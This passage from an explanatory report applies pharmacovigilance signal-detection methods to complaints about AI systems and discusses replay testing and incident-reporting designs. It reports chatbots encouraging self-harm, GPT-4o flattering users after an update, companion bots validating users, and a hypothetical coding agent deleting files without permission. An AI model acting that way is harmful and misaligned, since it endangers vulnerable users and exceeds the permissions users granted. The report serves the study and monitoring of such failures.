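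The jump was still there when they changed the half-life and other settings, so it doesn't depend on one choice of setting. But they link it to the 2023 releases of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. The adjustment for publicity is also risky, because people may search for deepfakes more often when deepfakes are doing more harm, and removing the effect of searches would then remove some of the real increase.

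The final label also depended on judgement. Under the full set of rules, deepfakes were endemic but mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler method that compares only two periods. The analyst starts with a precise "monitoring question", which sets out who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what time. The analyst then estimates the total harm and total exposure in each period, preferably from an authoritative count, otherwise from a combination of partial sources, and failing that from a range given by experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no answer.

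The two trends together lead to one of four verdicts:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Their main example asks how many conversations with Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm led a chatbot to encourage the harm, or fail to discourage it. Nobody publishes that number, so they built an estimate in three steps:

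1. From data on traffic and users, they estimated that Americans using chatbots in a given week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all chatbots for both years.
3. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that ChatGPT's default model answered badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

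| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad answers increased, but they made up a smaller share of the conversations, so the verdict is "mitigating". After allowing for errors in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give that verdict a probability of 58.6%. They give "escalating" a probability of 9.8%, and a probability of 31.6% that the data are too uncertain to classify.

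The totals may be much too high, because OpenAI measured its error rates on conversations it described as challenging, and ChatGPT probably did better on easier ones. The trend is more reliable, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out, much as under-reporting does in an ROR. But the estimated trend relies almost entirely on one company's figures about its own product. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may not have improved similarly.

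Comparing whole years also hides a sharp change within 2025. On the paper's assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad answers a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%), although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

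Incident catalogues contributed little to the result. They set a minimum for harm, but the OECD monitor's three individual cases from 2025 hardly constrain an estimate of 4 million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't reach a conclusion about cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failed ones go unreported.

### What each method needs

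| Method | What the analyst must know | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality analysis | Reports of many kinds of problem, on many products | A product has an unusually large share of reports about one event |
| Sequential test (Dai and colleagues) | Which harm to look for, each group's share of users, and a limit on differences in reporting | A group suffers the harm more often than the average user |
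| Phase model (Abraham and colleagues) | Dates of incidents, a measure of use, media attention, and the history of the technology | A type of harm is spreading, persistent or under control |
| Monitoring question (Mengesha and colleagues) | Rough totals for harm and use in two periods | Harm per use is rising or falling |

The three newer methods start with a harm that someone has already named. Mengesha and colleagues state that theirs won't identify new ways in which AI does harm. Disproportionality analysis doesn't require a named harm or a count of users, but it requires ordinary complaints, which the public AI catalogues lack.

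A developer could therefore use the methods in sequence. If an unusual ratio suggested that its chatbot often encouraged self-harm, the developer could use the sequential test to check whether teenagers were disproportionately harmed, and its usage records to check whether harm per conversation was rising. An outsider could calculate the ratio from published complaints, but would need the developer's data for most of the other checks.

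## What happens when the drug-safety calculation is run on AI reports?

The public AI catalogues are unsuitable for this calculation, so the example below uses invented numbers. Suppose a consumer agency has received 10,000 reports about several chatbots, on everything from billing errors to dangerous advice, and trained coders have sorted them by chatbot and behaviour:

| | Encouraged self-harm | Other problems |
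|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 960 |
| Other chatbots | 90 | 8,910 |

Encouraging self-harm accounts for 4% of reports about chatbot A and 1% of reports about the other chatbots, so the PRR is 4.0. The ROR is 4.1, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.0. If the behaviour were unrelated to the chatbot, A would have 13 such reports instead of 40, which gives an IC of 1.58 and an IC025 of about 1.06. A drug with these numbers would pass the Evans criteria, the usual IC test, and the EU's conditions on the ratio and the number of reports.

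That flag is right if A really does encourage self-harm more often than its rivals. This table changes one assumption at a time:

| What changes | A's self-harm reports | Comparator's self-harm reports | PRR | IC025 | Is A worse than its rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| A lawsuit quadruples A's self-harm reports | 40 of 1,030 | 90 of 9,000 | 3.9 | 1.0 | No |
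| Analysts count eight versions of A separately | 5 of 125 for each version | 125 of 9,875 | 3.2 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Every chatbot gets four times worse | 40 of 1,000 | 360 of 9,000 | 1.0 | −0.5 | No, they are equally bad |
| A's users notice the harm a quarter as often | 10 of 970 | 90 of 9,000 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Yes |

### Lawsuits and publicity

In the lawsuit example, A's users would normally have sent 10 self-harm reports among 1,000, the same share as for other chatbots. After a family sues A's developer and newspapers cover the case, A's users send 40 instead. This gives a PRR of 3.9, almost the same as the dangerous chatbot's 4.0.

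Chatbots already get this kind of publicity. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, then the latest in a series of such cases (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In one week of October, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The Focal News story seems to concern the same 15-year-old whose death the plaintiffs' lawyers had publicised six weeks earlier (Tech Justice Law, 2026), so one death can make news more than once.

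It is unclear how much this coverage increases complaints about chatbots, but a fourfold rise is plausible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that collects complaints about banks and lenders, received about 29,000 complaints about domestic money transfers in the first half of 2025, up from about 1,300 a year earlier. Experts quoted in American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* attributed that year's overall surge in complaints partly to payment scams and partly to news about the government dismantling the agency.

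As with drugs, an analyst can limit the calculation to reports that arrived before the publicity. The PRR in those reports should be about 1 if A is no worse than its rivals and about 4 if A is dangerous. This works only if there are enough early reports. Suppose A is dangerous and a quarter of all the reports came before the first lawsuit. A would have 10 self-harm reports among 250, and its IC025 would be about 0.4, which is high enough for a flag. If only a tenth came before, A would have 4 among 100, and its IC025 would be about −0.4, which is too low. With new lawsuits in June and October and more coverage in December, an analyst studying ChatGPT in 2026 would have trouble finding a period without publicity.

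Dropping the later reports also discards good evidence. Some people may recognise what happened to them only after reading about a similar case, and their reports can still be true. An analyst could instead calculate the ratio for a related behaviour that the lawsuits don't mention, such as encouraging people to starve themselves. That ratio would probably also be raised if the chatbot is careless with vulnerable users, but it might not be if publicity alone raised the self-harm ratio. This check would fail if the coverage made people more suspicious of everything the chatbot says.

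### Eight versions of one chatbot

In the versions example, A is as dangerous as in the original table, but its developer has released eight versions and analysts count each one as a separate product. Each version has 5 self-harm reports among its 125, which is more than the 1.6 expected but too few for a flag under the IC.

The British and European rules are more lenient here and would still flag all eight versions. But they would flag none if analysts split the reports further, into 20 versions with 2 self-harm reports each, because the rules require at least three such reports per version.

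Eight versions is realistic. In the figures Mengesha and colleagues used, ChatGPT's default model changed in August 2025 and again in October. At that pace, a chatbot would go through eight versions in about a year. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that users may choose a model other than the default, so the date of a conversation doesn't always identify the version.

Combining the versions restores the total of 40 reports and the flag, but it can also hide a fault in a single version. Suppose one version of A has 7 self-harm reports among 125, while the other seven versions are as safe as A's rivals and together have 9 among 875. The faulty version alone has an IC025 of about 0.7, so it is flagged. All eight versions combined have 16 among 1,000, a PRR of 1.6 and an IC025 of about −0.3, so A is not flagged. An analyst therefore has to try both groupings.

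A developer that first releases a new version to a small share of users wants to find problems at that stage, but small groups are the hardest to test. Dai and colleagues show that when harm is equally raised in two groups, their sequential test flags the larger group sooner. By the time a version has enough reports for a flag, the developer may have replaced it, and the flag is then useful mainly if the next version has the same fault.

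### A failure that every chatbot shares

Suppose self-harm rises from 1% to 4% of the reports for every chatbot. In a database of 10,000 reports, the number about self-harm rises from 100 to 400, but the PRR for every chatbot is still 1. The PRR compares each chatbot with the others, so it can't show that all of them have become worse.

The fault can go unflagged even when only some of A's rivals share it. If those rivals supply half of the comparator's reports, the comparator's share is 2.5% and A's PRR is only 1.6, which is too low to meet the Evans criteria. The IC would still narrowly flag the pair.

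Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests that this is because the models learned from much the same text, have similar architectures, and picked up similar habits from training on human feedback.

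Those correlations probably overstate the problem. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites more direct evidence from tests in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. It warns that the number of companies behind a set of models may overstate how different the models are.

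*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often we assume independent models would agree, and on which models and questions a study includes. This is a fair criticism of attempts to measure shared errors, but it matters less for signal detection. If every chatbot encourages self-harm equally often, the PRR is 1 whether they learned to do so from the same text or independently.

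None of these studies tested harmful advice. Complaints about self-harm involve more than one company. Mengesha and colleagues cite the settlement that Character.AI and Google agreed to in January 2026 over suicides and other harm to teenagers. They also found an entry in the AI Incident Database about chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. Some chatbots may still fail more often than others, so a comparison between them could find a difference.

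One remedy is to compare chatbots with their own past. A rise from 100 self-harm reports in 10,000 last year to 400 in 10,000 this year gives a ratio of 4, which is far too large to be chance. Comparing shares instead of totals also avoids the false alarm that EMA's algorithm for detecting sudden rises can raise when the number of users doubles.

The share of complaints about self-harm can rise without any chatbot getting worse. According to a survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If more people talk to chatbots about their health, including their mental health, self-harm may make up a larger share of the complaints. A year of lawsuits could have the same effect. If chatbots have encouraged self-harm at a steady rate since their launch, there is no period with a lower rate to compare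 them with.

Late reports also make the comparison less reliable. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with self-driving vehicles were reported after an average delay of 170 days in a database that relies on the press. Complaints from users would probably arrive faster, but recent months would still look safer than they were.

The other remedy is to add products that aren't chatbots. Drug regulators can detect a reaction common to a whole class of drugs because their databases also cover thousands of unrelated drugs. Suppose the agency also has 90,000 reports about search engines, games and other software, and 90 of them concern encouragement of self-harm. A's 4% now compares with about 0.45% for everything else, a PRR of 8.8, and the other chatbots would stand out too. But people confide in chatbots and seldom in other software, so the high ratio could come from problems users already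 have, as with diuretics and heart failure.

### Harm that users don't notice

People can report harm only if they realise that something went wrong. Overlooked harm changes the ratio only if users of one chatbot overlook a larger share of it than users of other chatbots do.

Suppose A's users notice encouragement of self-harm only a quarter as often as other people would. They send 10 reports instead of 40, and A's total falls to 970. The PRR is then 1.0, so A looks average even though it is four times as dangerous as its rivals. This is the lawsuit example in reverse, and it could easily happen, because a chatbot may do harm by agreeing with its users. Someone in despair may find such a chatbot kind and understanding, and see nothing to complain about. Mengesha and colleagues describe companion chatbots as designed to validate their users' thinking instead of challenging it.

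Far more harm can occur than is reported. In the OECD monitor for 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found individual cases totaling four instances of harm. Even if their estimate of 4 million bad answers that year is a hundred times too high, there were 10,000 bad answers for each recorded instance, though most probably didn't injure anyone.

Some users do notice. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission about ChatGPT and mental illness, which the outlet obtained through a freedom of information request. Relatives notice too, and parents brought several of the lawsuits over suicides. An agency could invite reports from families, teachers and therapists, and record who sent each one. But a parent who first reads the conversations after a child's death is too late to help that child, and nobody may ever read the conversations of an adult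 who lives alone.

More reporting won't solve this problem. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that studying harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies that run the chatbots. A company can check a random sample of conversations even if nobody has complained. Outsiders can ask every chatbot the same test questions. This would also reveal a failure that all the chatbots share, but only if someone has thought of the right question.

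### Coordinated and machine-written reports

The calculations so far assume that every report comes from a person with a real complaint. In the earlier case, A is no worse than its rivals and has 10 self-harm reports among 1,000. Eleven invented complaints would raise that to 21 among 1,011, giving a PRR of 2.1 and an IC025 of about 0.1. Those values are enough to flag A under the British, European and IC rules. A rival company, an angry customer or a law firm looking for clients could write eleven complaints in an afternoon.

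Hiding a real signal takes more work, but software could do it. If A really has 40 self-harm reports among 1,000, adding 2,000 trivial complaints about A's login page would lower its PRR to 1.3 and remove the flag.

The CFPB's complaint database has been abused on a large scale. According to the agency's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), complaints rose from about 352,000 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of the 2025 total concerned credit reports. The agency links the increase to language models and AI agents that help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious complaints, and says that fraudulent complaints make it harder to monitor risk in financial markets. The motive is usually money. People with bad debts, or firms they hire, dispute accurate entries in the hope that a credit bureau will delete them.

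Much of the complaint text is copied. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a blog post by a commentator on fraud, used an AI model to analyse 3.8 million published complaint texts and found that 43% came from templates. But people with real problems also use templates. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, argues that the numbers reflect genuine mistakes in credit reports. The CFPB's own figures give this some support, since companies closed 40% of the credit-reporting complaints they received with non-monetary relief, which includes correcting a record. However, some companies may have granted relief only because it was cheaper than contesting the complaint.

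Identical wording is a poor test of whether a complaint is false. The eight state lawsuits against OpenAI share long identical passages because the states used the same lawyers. Software that removes duplicate text might count them as a single complaint. That could be right when counting independent evidence, but it could undercount the people harmed. Language models make the test less reliable because they can describe one invented event in many different ways or make many honest reports sound alike.

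AI also makes honest complaints easier to send. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on public services. Ten involved complaints to regulators. In nearly all 84, people seem to have used a language model to write the text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers can't say how much of each surge AI caused, because they selected cases in which someone had already blamed it.

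If AI helps users of every chatbot complain about every kind of problem, the ratios barely change. They would change if a chatbot helped its users complain about billing but talked them out of complaining about its advice.

Agencies can make false complaints harder to send. In June 2026 the CFPB announced stronger identity checks. According to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026), it introduced two-factor login, asked people to disclose when they file for someone else, and planned to verify addresses. Such measures also keep out honest people. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* quotes a critic who says that a limit on complaints from one internet address would affect people who file from a library. Schmitz and colleagues likewise note that governments can introduce fees and rate limits quickly,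 but that these make services harder to use. A teenager who has talked to a chatbot about suicide may be especially unwilling to give a name and address.

The CFPB also tells people to wait 45 days after disputing an entry with a credit bureau before they complain to the agency. If a chatbot has eight versions a year, each lasts about 46 days, so a similar rule for AI would delay most complaints until the version was about to be replaced.

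Companies that are allowed to remove false complaints could also remove genuine ones. In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, and one credit bureau returned more than 90% of them. Either that bureau received nearly all the fraud or it used the label far more freely than others did. The CFPB doesn't publish complaints that companies return in this way. If A's developer could remove 30 of A's 40 self-harm reports like this, A's PRR would drop from 4.0 to 1.0. Someone independent of the developer has to decide which reports to reject, and should keep the rejected reports so that others can check those decisions.

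### When a flag would be informative

A flag on chatbot A is informative if A's risk explains it better than differences in reporting do. If the agency knows how many people use each chatbot, it can adapt the method that Dai and colleagues developed for groups of users. Suppose A has 10% of all chatbot users. Its users sent 40 of the 130 self-harm reports, or 31%, which is about 3.1 times their share of all users. If A's users are at most 1.5 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, their risk is at least 3.1 / 1.5, or about twice the average.

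This conclusion depends on the limit of 1.5. In the lawsuit example, A's users are 3.1 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, so the same calculation would appear to prove a danger that doesn't exist. Reporting rates can also differ widely without publicity. In the mortgage simulations by Dai and colleagues, the group that over-reported most did so by a factor of 1.4 when applicants with healthy finances complained most, 2.3 when everyone complained, and 2.7 when those in the worst position complained most. With a limit of 2.7, the agency could conclude only that the risk to A's users is at least 1.1 times the average.

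False reports need a limit of their own. Dai and colleagues give a second formula, for the share of a group that suffers the harm:

share harmed ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)

β measures how over-represented the group is among the reports. F and T are the reporting rates of the group's unharmed and harmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate among all users. T must be larger than F. For A, β is 3.1, so if unharmed users of A could be reporting at 3.1 times the average rate, the formula gives zero and the flag is not evidence of harm.

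False reports from unharmed users can outnumber true reports because there are so many more unharmed users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users suffers the harm and half of those report it. If 1 in 1,000 unharmed users sends a mistaken or invented report, about two-thirds of all reports are false.

A flag on a chatbot would therefore be worth acting on under these conditions:

- The collection includes ordinary complaints about many products, some of which are unlikely to share the fault.
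- Users can see the failure for themselves, and one chatbot's users are about as likely to notice it as another's.
- The excess is already there in reports from before any publicity, and it remains after an independent check for duplicates and invented reports.
- The analyst has tried the calculation for single versions and for the whole product.
- The ratio is larger than any plausible difference in reporting.

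ChatGPT's encouragement of self-harm fails most of these conditions. The lawsuits are famous, many users may not notice the harm, and other chatbots may have the same fault, so a PRR of 4 would be hard to interpret.

Suppose one company's coding agent has a PRR of 4 for deleting files without permission, meaning that lost files make up four times as large a share of its users' reports as of everyone else's. Users can see that the files are gone. If no newspaper has covered the problem and no lawyer is looking for clients, a greater readiness to report lost files probably doesn't explain the high PRR. The calculation is most informative about failures that are easy to see and have not been publicized.

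## How could a flagged AI failure be confirmed, and who would do it?

A PRR of 4 would make the coding agent worth investigating, but someone would still have to establish whether it deletes files without permission, and how often. Doctors can seldom risk giving a patient the suspect drug again (a rechallenge), but investigators can often repeat an AI failure without hurting anyone. They can give the agent the same instructions in a copy of the same folder and see whether it deletes the files again, or replay a chatbot conversation that ended in a suicide.

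Balendran and colleagues propose two tests of this kind for AI in health care. A reproducibility test, their counterpart to rechallenge, looks for the exact conditions under which an error occurs, then varies them to find similar errors. An ablation study removes or replaces one part of the system at a time to find the part responsible, which could be a scanner, the software that prepares the images, or a doctor's reading of the result.

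### From one complaint to a failure rate

If a user reports that the agent deleted a folder of photographs while tidying a disk, the company first has to find the session and the exact version of everything involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's users can attach a conversation ID to a complaint, which staff can use to find the logs. A full reconstruction also needs the system prompt, the state of the agent's tools, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

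These records may not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. A user who notices after six weeks that the photographs are gone could find that the records have been deleted too. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for risky uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

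Next, the company reruns the session many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the agent deletes the folder in 1 of every 200 runs, there is a 61% chance that it won't delete the folder in any of 100 reruns. The company needs about 600 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. For a short task, 600 reruns cost much less than a trial with 600 patients.

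Long conversations are harder to replay. If the chatbot's third answer comes out differently, the user's fourth message may no longer make sense. Investigators can keep the recorded conversation fixed up to some point and regenerate only the next answer, but this tests only that answer, not gradual drift over several months. The chatbot may also have used stored memories of the user, and investigators would need those memories as they were at the time. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not allow this kind of tracing.

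The company can next compare versions of the agent. Suppose the latest version deletes the folder in 12 of 1,000 reruns and the previous version does so in 2 of 1,000. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the update probably made the agent worse. The company can then remove lines of the system prompt, or individual tools, to narrow down the cause.

Removing one possible cause at a time can miss causes that do harm only in combination. OpenAI suspected such a combination after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, because each change had looked beneficial on its own. Investigators also can't compare the newer version with the older one if the company retired the older one without keeping the model and the software around it.

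Reruns show how often the agent fails in one situation, but not how often users get into that situation. The provider's logs can show this, because they include sessions that nobody complained about. Suppose the provider searches a random sample of 100,000 sessions for each version and finds 30 unauthorised deletions with the new version and 10 with the old. The rates are 3 and 1 per 10,000 sessions, a ratio of 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 6. The Vaccine Safety Datalink provided this kind of rate for myocarditis.

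People would have to check what the search finds, because software that wrongly flags 1 session in 1,000 would add about 100 false deletions to the 30 real ones. But checking means employees read users' private sessions, and removing names doesn't fully protect those users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. For a chatbot that encourages self-harm, the logs would show the bad answers but not what users did afterwards.

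Outsiders can't confirm a flagged failure alone. According to Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. Ezell and colleagues add that developers may not use the best methods to find causes and have little incentive to publish what they find. These researchers want investigators to have secure access to the model after severe incidents, at the company's offices if necessary.

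When anyone can download a model's weights, outsiders can keep every version and replay a failure themselves, but nobody holds all the logs, because people run the model on their own computers.

### How Anthropic traced a wave of complaints

In early March 2026 Anthropic began to investigate complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent. They were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three causes that staff eventually found:

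| Began | What changed | What users noticed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to reduce delays | The agent seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | It became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | The system prompt told the agent to keep its messages short | It wrote worse code | 20 April |

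Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The API, through which other companies' software uses the same models, was unaffected. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the models themselves "were not to blame". Someone who had coded the complaints only by model name would have looked for the fault in the models.

Replay initially failed to reproduce the second fault because two unrelated changes hid it, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The third fault came from a new instruction that had shown no problems in several weeks of testing before release. Staff found it through ablation, removing lines of the system prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis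 possible by sending feedback through the product or posting reproducible examples online.

This is the company's own account, and it concerns bad code rather than danger to people. It gives no failure rate from the logs. It also doesn't show whether complaints fell after each fix, which would have been a useful equivalent of dechallenge.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a similar episode at Anthropic, in which complaints from August and September 2025 also looked like normal variation at first. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults.

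### Who hears about failures first

Users and staff often notice problems that automatic monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

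The "people" include both Microsoft's engineers and its customers. Most of the serious incidents were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter, though Chen and colleagues say users often identified those. The 38.3% may have fallen since, because nearly half of the AI services were then still in development or preview.

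Customers usually complain to the company they deal with. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A government website for AI problems would therefore miss most complaints unless companies had to pass on the ones they received, as drug companies must.

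### Three designs for a reporting system

Three proposals from 2025 discuss who should report and who should receive the reports: the paper by Wei and Heim that cites this poll; *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues; and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues for California's governor.

| | Gailmard and colleagues | Wei and Heim | Bommasani and colleagues |
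|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Developers, for a few severe kinds of event | Companies, for severe harm, with details to follow later | Developers, for a narrow set of harms at first |
| Voluntary reports | Users and companies that build on the models | Users, employees and others, including near misses | Users |
| Confidentiality | Anonymous or confidential channels, with anonymised data for the public | Depends on who reports and what they fear | Confidential to government, which may share anonymised findings |
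| Triage | One intake point that sends reports to existing agencies | Local or industry systems pass on the most important cases | Agencies with expertise in the area get the reports |
| Staffing | Help from universities | Not a main topic | Agencies need enough staff to review reports |

The proposals broadly agree, but they are not independent, because Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho also worked on the California report and wrote the Stanford brief.

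Wei and Heim's approach differs mainly in keeping punishment separate from learning. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Pilots and other aviation workers therefore send voluntary reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

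A copy of this scheme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. An AI version could easily attract few companies too. AI companies compete fiercely and already keep much about their models secret, and their staff have almost no unions of the kind that help run other aviation reporting programmes.

All three proposals have a drawback for signal detection. Narrow mandatory reports would leave out the ordinary complaints that a PRR needs for comparison, and voluntary reports might supply too few. Companies could solve this by sending a public body coded totals of all their complaints, by product and behaviour, alongside full reports on the severe cases. The body could calculate the ratios from the totals and ask for a replay when one was unusually high. It would need the power to audit the coding, because a company could hide a problem by filing it under "other".

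The California report also suggests excusing developers from some reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. That seems unwise, because incident reports are most valuable for failures that testing missed.

Existing regulators could then act on confirmed failures. Gailmard and colleagues would send problems with AI medical devices to the FDA and aviation problems to the existing aviation scheme. A general chatbot that gives dangerous advice has no obvious regulator in the United States, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against unsafe or deceptive products.

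### Cost, trivial reports and lawsuits

Reviewing reports can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. By comparison, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

Stanford HAI argues that a reporting system doesn't necessarily need massive spending or a new agency, because it can start small and use outside partners. RADAR, a partnership of academics and regulators that began in 1998, is a precedent. It found reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and routine reporting had missed. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits of the cyberattack reports probably far exceed their cost. The balance for AI is unknown, and Wei and Heim acknowledge that they did no full cost-benefit analysis.

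Trivial reports may also bury important ones. Gailmard and colleagues and the California report both recommend narrow criteria partly for this reason. Clear criteria also make evasion harder. Wei and Heim describe car makers that exploited vague rules by denying to US investigators that their vehicles had safety defects. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied.

A PRR needs trivial reports, though, and nobody has to read them individually. Reports from people aren't necessarily worse than automatic alerts. At Microsoft, 6.6% of the AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. But engineers and cloud customers know more about software than the general public, and the large number of false complaints to the CFPB shows how much worse the problem can get when anyone can submit a report.

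The hardest objection is that a company may prefer not to run the test because the results could be used against it in a lawsuit. A company that replays a fatal conversation 1,000 times and gets 30 dangerous answers has created evidence for the family's lawyers. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that opponents will use them in court. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

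Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from penalties if they report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. Too much protection would remove a reason to be careful. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement deterred unsafe practices.

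The law could protect a company's report and its reruns, but not the original conversation. It could also require the company to keep that conversation and the model version, so that the family's own expert could replay the conversation on that version.
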